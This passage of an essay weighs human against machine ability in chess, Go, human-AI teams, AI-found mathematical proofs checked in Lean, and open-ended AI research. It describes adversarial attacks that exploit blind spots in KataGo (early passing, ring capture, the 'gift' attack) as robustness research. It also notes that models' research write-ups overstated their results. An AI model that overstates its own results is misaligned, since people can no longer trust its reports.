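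AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. As the network evaluates a position, its internal activity can be written as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, v, and that the product v·z is higher when more of the concept is present. They compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and solved for the simplest v that satisfied

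v·z(preferred line) ≥ v·z(worse line)

at each step. (For concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality.) "Simplest" here means the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most of the entries in v to zero.

Most of the directions they found were of no use for teaching. To filter them, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because grandmasters' games accounted for them about as well as AlphaZero's did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

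Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), lists one of them as rated 2600–2700 and three as rated 2700–2800. Each first solved four puzzles for each concept. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations but no explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

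| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it there by a seemingly wasteful detour, first putting it on a more aggressive square, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so several moves later White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, a sacrifice that loses without the weakness. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson, and in two out of four afterwards.

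Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts taught, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Grandmasters sometimes wrote down AlphaZero's move as a possibility, then rejected it for a more familiar one.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight scores rose by at least one puzzle and two fell by at least one, the standard error would normally be at least 0.3. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

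The study also had no control group, so the new puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may just have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. A comparison with grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would help show whether the players learned a particular concept or just learned to expect surprising moves.

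Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they may not have narrowed the gap in playing strength. The puzzles came from positions selected to illustrate AlphaZero's concepts, and nobody measured whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards. A person also still considers moves one after another, while an engine examines thousands of positions or more for each move. People can thus learn some of a machine's concepts, as the asymmetry claim allows, and still play far worse than it does.

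### A blind spot in KataGo

From 2022, a different kind of study cast doubt on how complete the machines' lead was. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against copies of themselves. This attacker instead played against a fixed copy of KataGo, which it could consult to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore learn a strategy that was bad in general but worked against KataGo.

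The first attacker exploited a detail of the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against a version of KataGo with that rule. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, sometimes until one move before. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any professional, the attacker won 97.3% of games. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

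The attacker was terrible at Go and lost even to amateurs. The Elo formula would rate a player who scores 97.3% against KataGo about 620 points above KataGo, which is itself stronger than the professionals. But Elo gives each player a single number, so it cannot represent a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the trick without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Others used the same trick against several other strong programs. One participant in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go forum discussion, mentions a success by a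 player ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur grade.

Pelrine applied the trick to a new opponent more successfully than the attacking program did. The program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a Go program it had not trained against, because it chose its moves on the assumption that Leela Zero would reply like KataGo. Pelrine understood the idea well enough to adapt it, and beat Leela Zero even when Leela Zero examined 100,000 positions per move.

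### What the defences achieved

The developer of KataGo responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with the dangerous ring. KataGo soon learned to beat the original attacker. Wang's team then trained the attacker further, and it began to win again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One involved nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat a defender, which then learned to resist it. The table gives the results of both studies. "Search" is the number of positions the defending program examined per move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 are enough for superhuman play.

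| Defence | Attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice with rings, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| More practice, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Further practice, May 2024 | Ring attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
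| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the delay brings a dead group of the attacker's stones back to life. KataGo's input includes which moves this rule forbids, but it still makes the mistake.

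KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, so it might have had trouble recognising a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore also trained a professional-level program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but ring attacks beat that program too. They now suspect self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may rarely meet the positions it misjudges. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a network that combines the two designs, but against the original attacker, and the results above show that resisting an old attacker is much easier than resisting a new one.

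The defences stopped the attacks they were built for, and made new ones need more computing power or win less reliably when the defender searched deeply. In *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. But the separately trained ring attacker, which won 81% of its games, still used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it beat.

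### Average strength and worst-case strength

Ratings measure average strength, which is how well a player does against its usual opponents. Worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent best suited to exploit it. KataGo's average strength is far above any human's, but its worst-case strength was so low that an amateur could beat it with a handicap. This gap is possible because ordinary opponents almost never play into the weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before them. The weakness also has little bearing on Shin's study, which used KataGo as the judge, because professionals rarely build such rings.

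The table tennis robot Ace counts as a professional-level player because it wins points, however strange its methods, and the same standard should apply to people. Pelrine repeatedly beat a superhuman Go program without help during the game, so an unaided human can sometimes beat a top program at Go.

However, a trick that works against one kind of opponent doesn't close the machines' lead, which is what the asymmetry claim is about. Pelrine could not have beaten KataGo with normal good play, and the trick stopped working in its original form once KataGo had trained against it. The trick also came from a machine, which needed the equivalent of about six years on a single data-centre chip to find and perfect it.

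The attacks do show a different kind of human advantage. People understand the danger to the ring after seeing it once or twice, and can then defend a ring of any size or shape. KataGo had thousands of examples and still failed when the shape changed slightly. Human players also remember being tricked, while a released program plays the same way until its developer retrains it. A fair comparison would set attackers against human professionals too, but nobody can make a professional play the millions of practice games that an attacker needs.

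Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so a similar trick may not exist for Stockfish. Chess engines rely much more on searching through concrete moves, and search made the attacks on Go programs harder, though not impossible.

### People and machines on the same side

A person and a machine working together might beat either one alone, since people know things that machines miss. Kasparov promoted this idea after losing to Deep Blue. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each player could consult a computer during the game. They drew the match 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers shortly before. The computers removed most of Kasparov's advantage because they helped both players avoid mistakes in calculation.

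In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters with laptops beat Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament with three ordinary computers. They were good at deciding which positions to examine and at comparing different engines' answers. Kasparov concluded that weak players with machines and a good way of working could beat both a strong computer and a strong player who used one badly.

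The advantage that teams of people and engines had over engines alone disappeared in the 2010s as engines improved. No single match marks the change, but by late in the decade an engine alone could do at least as well as the best teams in freestyle events. In a normal game, a person who overruled the engine was more likely to weaken its play than to improve it. People have the best remaining chance to contribute in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Even there, most games between top players end in draws, so any human contribution is hard to detect.

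Simple arithmetic shows how a partner can stop adding strength even while still being right about some things. Suppose a machine answers 90% of questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63% | 7% |
| Person wrong | 27% | 3% |

A team that always knew which answer to trust would be right 97% of the time. If the person cannot tell which answer is right and accepts the machine's in 80% of disagreements, the team is right in 63% + 0.8 × 27% + 0.2 × 7%, or 86%, of cases. That is much better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. To beat the machine, a person who always held firm when right would also have to give way in at least three quarters of the disagreements where the machine was right.

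Experiments outside chess show the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size (the difference in averages divided by the typical spread of the scores) of −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would be at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. The teams did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, which would put the average team at about the 74th percentile of people's results.

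Adding the AI improved people's results by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding people reduced the AI's results by 0.54 where the AI was better. This fits what happened in chess, where the human contribution shrank as the engine's lead grew. The type of task also made a clear difference. Teams lost 0.27 on decisions, such as classifying an image, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as writing a text. That gain was too uncertain to rule out zero, and only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Giving people the AI's explanation or its level of confidence made no reliable difference.

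In most of these experiments, the AI made a suggestion and the person had the final say, so the averages don't show that every form of teamwork fails. The freestyle winners of 2005 succeeded because of how they divided the work with their computers, and the meta-analysis includes few experiments in which people and AI divided the work.

Later trials with doctors gave mixed results. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians diagnose written cases and gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. In a 2025 trial, Goh's team asked 92 physicians to make decisions about treatment and follow-up, which are more open-ended than diagnosis. Access to GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by about 6.5 percentage points, to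 roughly the level of GPT-4 alone. Doctors using GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone in either trial, and models have become much stronger since.

A weaker player can still help a stronger one that has a known flaw. KataGo misjudges positions in which a ring of its stones is in danger, and it keeps losing to attacks that exploit this. An amateur who could recognise these positions and stepped in only when one arose would add nothing in most games, but could save KataGo from those attacks.

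## Mathematics and research: can people follow what machines find?

Go professionals improved by studying programs that beat them at a game they already knew well. Mathematicians had a harder job in 2026, because AI systems settled famous problems that no person had solved. Anyone can check one of these results by hand in a few minutes, but another was 17 million lines of code that nobody had read.

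### The record of 2026

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős expected the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane to grow only slightly faster than *n*. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, so people could follow this argument soon after the model produced it.

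In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the announcement as a very casual post on X. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Akhil Mathew prompted the question and the AI model Claude Fable did work that led to the answer. The paper also independently verifies the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle. People have since tried to explain why the counterexample works. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, accounts for which terms appear in the formula, but not for the numbers in front of them.

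On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly one in 11. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all of these formal proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

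That autumn, mathematicians worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes their work and quotes one of them calling the proof's implications "staggering".

Two more results appeared in November. One is about multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers, which takes about *n*³ steps by the usual method. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true answer to be 2. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means about a billion steps instead of the trillion needed by the usual method. OpenAI had published the faster method in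 October, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November paper added the proof that no method can do better, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, another proof checker.

The other result was the Riemann hypothesis itself. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes below any given number is always close to a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

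In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof for all of them, which he had found with Claude. It also covers a generalisation to a larger family of functions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who observed that Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude with expert knowledge, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt. The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean, written in about six weeks.

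### Finding and checking

The Jacobian counterexample shows how different finding an answer can be from checking it. The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or flattens space locally. The conjecture was that another map of the same type could then always reverse it, so two different inputs would never give the same output.

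The counterexample turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into (*u*, *v*, *w*), where

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). School arithmetic is enough to confirm this. For the second input, 1 + *xy* = −1/2, so *u* = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and *w* = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The determinant takes longer to calculate by hand, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code for verifying the counterexample.

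Finding the formula is much harder than checking it. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables can have up to 120 terms, so a map made of three such polynomials can have up to 360 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try, and the real formula contains larger numbers. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the answer was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The machine must therefore have narrowed the search greatly. An undergraduate could check the result, so the human disadvantage here was entirely in finding it.

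The Riemann hypothesis is true, so it can't be settled by a single counterexample, as a false general statement can. No number of examples proves it either, so verifying it means checking every step of an argument, and this argument had more steps than any person could read.

### What a proof checker guarantees

To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the definitions, the axioms and what came before. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it. The kernel rejects failed attempts, so even an AI system that is often wrong can produce a reliable proof.

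Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask before trusting a Lean proof. According to Torres, the first is whether the theorem written in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians have in mind. The others are whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is the one announced, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel.

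*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports an independent check that finished the day after the release. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written kernel also checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind them and found no errors. A kernel bug is therefore very unlikely, because two different programs would have to make compatible mistakes. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof the same day.

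The statement is the only part that people still have to check by reading. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, a 2025 paper, describes a project that had already added a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis to Lean's library, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit his proof. Such statements are easy to get wrong. For example, the library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, and someone who forgets this can write a theorem that doesn't mean what they intended, which the kernel will then check as written.

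A faulty definition matters much less inside a proof than in the theorem being proved. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an independent audit of the Riemann files, considers a definition that is trivially true. The final theorem might be almost empty if its meaning depended on such a definition. But if the definition appears only in an intermediate step, the theorem is safe, because the kernel has checked that step with the definition as written.

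Human review has never offered a comparable guarantee. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recalls that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and were reportedly only "99% certain" at the end. Hales then led a project that finished formalising the proof in 2014. Fukui, a psychiatrist with no training in Lean, tried to formalise his own proof about magic squares after a referee doubted it without finding an error. Having to state the last step separately revealed that the manuscript had never proved it.

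### From 17 million lines to a readable proof

Lean could confirm that the Riemann hypothesis is true without showing anyone why. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said, as quoted by McBurnett. Instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge had released only a four-page note, in which he put the length of a written version at over 250,000 pages. He later admitted that this figure was a joke and that the real one was about 60,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

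The proof became much shorter within days. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original code, and the rest built the mathematical theories it relied on. Volunteers found that automatically deleting unused code would save only about 8%, and that version never compiled. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then rewrote the whole proof with Claude. Their version has about 76,000 lines, and an ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two. The original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine.

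Mathematicians also began to put the argument into words. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, which reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions but doesn't prove them. Before the end of November, Liu (2026) gave a full proof of more than 550 pages in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It follows Sernau's shorter arrangement but doesn't refer to the Lean code. In outline, the argument limits the size of the same mathematical object from above and from below. Comparing the two limits bounds the error in counting primes, and that bound forces the zeros onto the line.

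These versions greatly reduce the time a person would need. At ten pages a day, 60,000 pages would take over 16 years to study, but 550 would take about eight weeks. Real understanding would take longer, since the argument draws on most branches of modern number theory. Many mathematicians are interested, though. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof.

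De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that the original files should not count as a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and it has to give them insight. They are right that mathematicians usually want more from a proof than certainty. But even if the files are not a proof by this definition, they let mathematicians rely on the hundreds of results that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Tao, whose lecture McBurnett quotes, is more practical. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it.

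### Deutsch's argument and the reply

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, people can always catch up with machines in understanding.

Deutsch's argument starts from the theory of computing. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that another computer can, and a person with pencil and paper can work through the same program one step at a time. People can therefore carry out any computation that a machine can. Deutsch also thinks that the human ability to create explanations has no built-in limit on its subject matter. If he is right, only a lack of speed or memory could stop people from understanding an explanation, and they can extend both with tools.

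Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have similarly argued that the brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reply that people have limited amounts of all three. They argue that even if the brain is universal in theory, it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel that their intelligence is general only because they cannot see their blind spots.

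Nobody can match an Nvidia H100 chip by being patient. A person who did one operation per second with pencil and paper, without resting, would need more than a million years to repeat what the chip does in a thirtieth of a second.

Deutsch answers persuasively that understanding a computation doesn't require carrying it out. A programmer can understand why a sorting program works without sorting a billion names by hand. Many of the problems that Goldfeder and colleagues have in mind may also have no explanation. Suppose a rule assigns a random yes or no to every combination of answers to 40 yes-or-no questions. The rule is a list of about a trillion entries, and a person taking in 10 bits per second would need some 3,500 years to read it. A machine could store the list but would not understand the rule any better, because there is nothing to understand beyond the list.

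Deutsch is therefore talking about what people could understand in principle, with tools and unlimited time, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues are talking about what a person can learn to do within a lifetime. They point out that even Magnus Carlsen is poor at chess compared with a computer, and no argument about universality changes that. The strict form of the asymmetry claim concerns unaided people, so Deutsch's argument does not refute it, but it does count against the stronger idea that machines will discover things people can never comprehend.

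The Riemann proof supports Deutsch so far, but it also shows how much his argument relies on tools. Claude helped to shorten the code, and AI systems helped to write Rubinstein's guide. There may be true statements whose shortest proofs are far too long for anyone to read. If a kernel checked such a proof, people could know that the statement was true, but nobody could take in the whole proof. Mathematicians have already lived with something like this. Fukui notes that about 100 authors spread the original classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, over hundreds of articles, and that no referee ever read them all.

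### Research without an answer key

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the proof as the point at which AI overtook people in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. This is fair for proving a stated theorem, but most research offers neither of the advantages AI had here. People had chosen nearly all the problems, from Riemann's hypothesis to the question Mathew raised, and the kernel could conclusively check each attempt.

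In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. The two models that had not seen the human method spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated the results.

Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent one. The test covers only one method, which makes it a narrow basis for judging AI research in general. The task was clear enough that the models could measure whether a method helped, but they had trouble thinking of something worth measuring.

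In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may be hard on other people's answers to their own questions. Still, the agents could do the programming, which is the part a computer can test, but failed at judging what would count as a good answer.

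Time limits also affect who is ahead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on AI research tasks in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the people scored twice as high as the agents. The comparison dates from 2024, and agents have improved greatly since, so the point at which people overtake them has probably moved. Machines can also do some work that lacks an exact check. The same review describes a test of professional work, such as writing reports, in 44 occupations, where graders rated the best 2025 model's output at least as good as an expert's in just under half of cases.

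In November, Kapoor and colleagues called the difference between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks a "growing chasm". The claim that it is growing is easier to defend in mathematics than in other fields, because the proofs of autumn 2026 showed such rapid progress on verifiable tasks. A growing gap doesn't mean that progress on open-ended tasks has stopped.

### How much data learning takes

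People also still seem to learn more from less data than language models do. The models train on far more words than a person ever encounters. Margondai and colleagues report that models limited to roughly the number of words a child encounters rarely match those trained on large datasets, even when they are designed to learn from so little text.

Counting only the words people learn from overstates their advantage, because it leaves out what they see and do. It is fairer to compare how much information people and AI systems need to learn something new when they already know a lot. ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, tests this by showing a few examples of an unfamiliar rule and asking the solver to apply it. People succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, typically in about two minutes, whereas leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. Those systems are now out of date, so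 the scores show only that people had a large advantage in 2025. People showed the same advantage in Go, where they grasped the ring attack much faster than KataGo did.

Inefficient learning may not matter much for a task that many people need done, because a company can pay for the data once and then copy the trained model many times. It matters much more in a new field, where only five relevant experiments may exist. Mathematics largely avoids this problem, because a system with a proof checker can generate its own practice material and check immediately which attempts succeeded.

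### Which division predicts the gaps?

The cases with clear results fit a division between closed and open-ended tasks better than one between physical skills and information processing. Closed tasks have fixed rules and a quick, exact check of success, while open-ended tasks lack one or both. If the main divide were between physical skills and information processing, people should be ahead in nearly all physical skills and machines in nearly all information processing.

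| | Closed task | Open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Physical skill | Table tennis and drone racing: machines have beaten professionals or champions | Housework in unfamiliar homes: people lead |
| Information processing | Chess, Go and proving stated theorems: machines lead | Inventing a training method and answering new research questions: people lead |

Dividing tasks by whether they are physical correctly predicts two of these four boxes, and dividing them by whether they are closed predicts all four. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because it is easy to choose examples that fit once the results are known. Narayanan's criticism of Moravec's paradox showed that a selected list of tasks can produce almost any pattern.

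Some tasks clearly don't fit. Turning off a stove in a simulated kitchen has fixed rules and an automatic check, but a simulated robot usually failed at it. Counting objects in a picture has one right answer, but people still beat machines at some versions of it. Conversely, the best models were already close to professionals at some open-ended office work in 2025. Even in mathematics, a problem with an exact check may be far too hard for a machine, as were most of the 4,000 that OpenAI's model attempted.

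Being able to check results quickly seems to help a machine most when it can also practise many times under conditions close to the real task. Ace could play a vast number of simulated table tennis games, and a theorem prover can try as many arguments as its owner will pay for. Simulations of cloth are less accurate, so a robot learning to fold shirts benefits much less from being able to check whether a shirt is folded. Physical skills are therefore often harder for machines, but part of the reason is a lack of realistic practice, which engineers can change.

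People can also turn an open task into a closed one. Before proof checkers, experts could take years to decide whether a long proof was correct, and they might still disagree. Lean, a proof checker, made this a closed task, but only after people had spent years writing definitions and formal statements. If researchers could do the same for biology or law, machines would probably improve quickly there too, but the researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a right answer.
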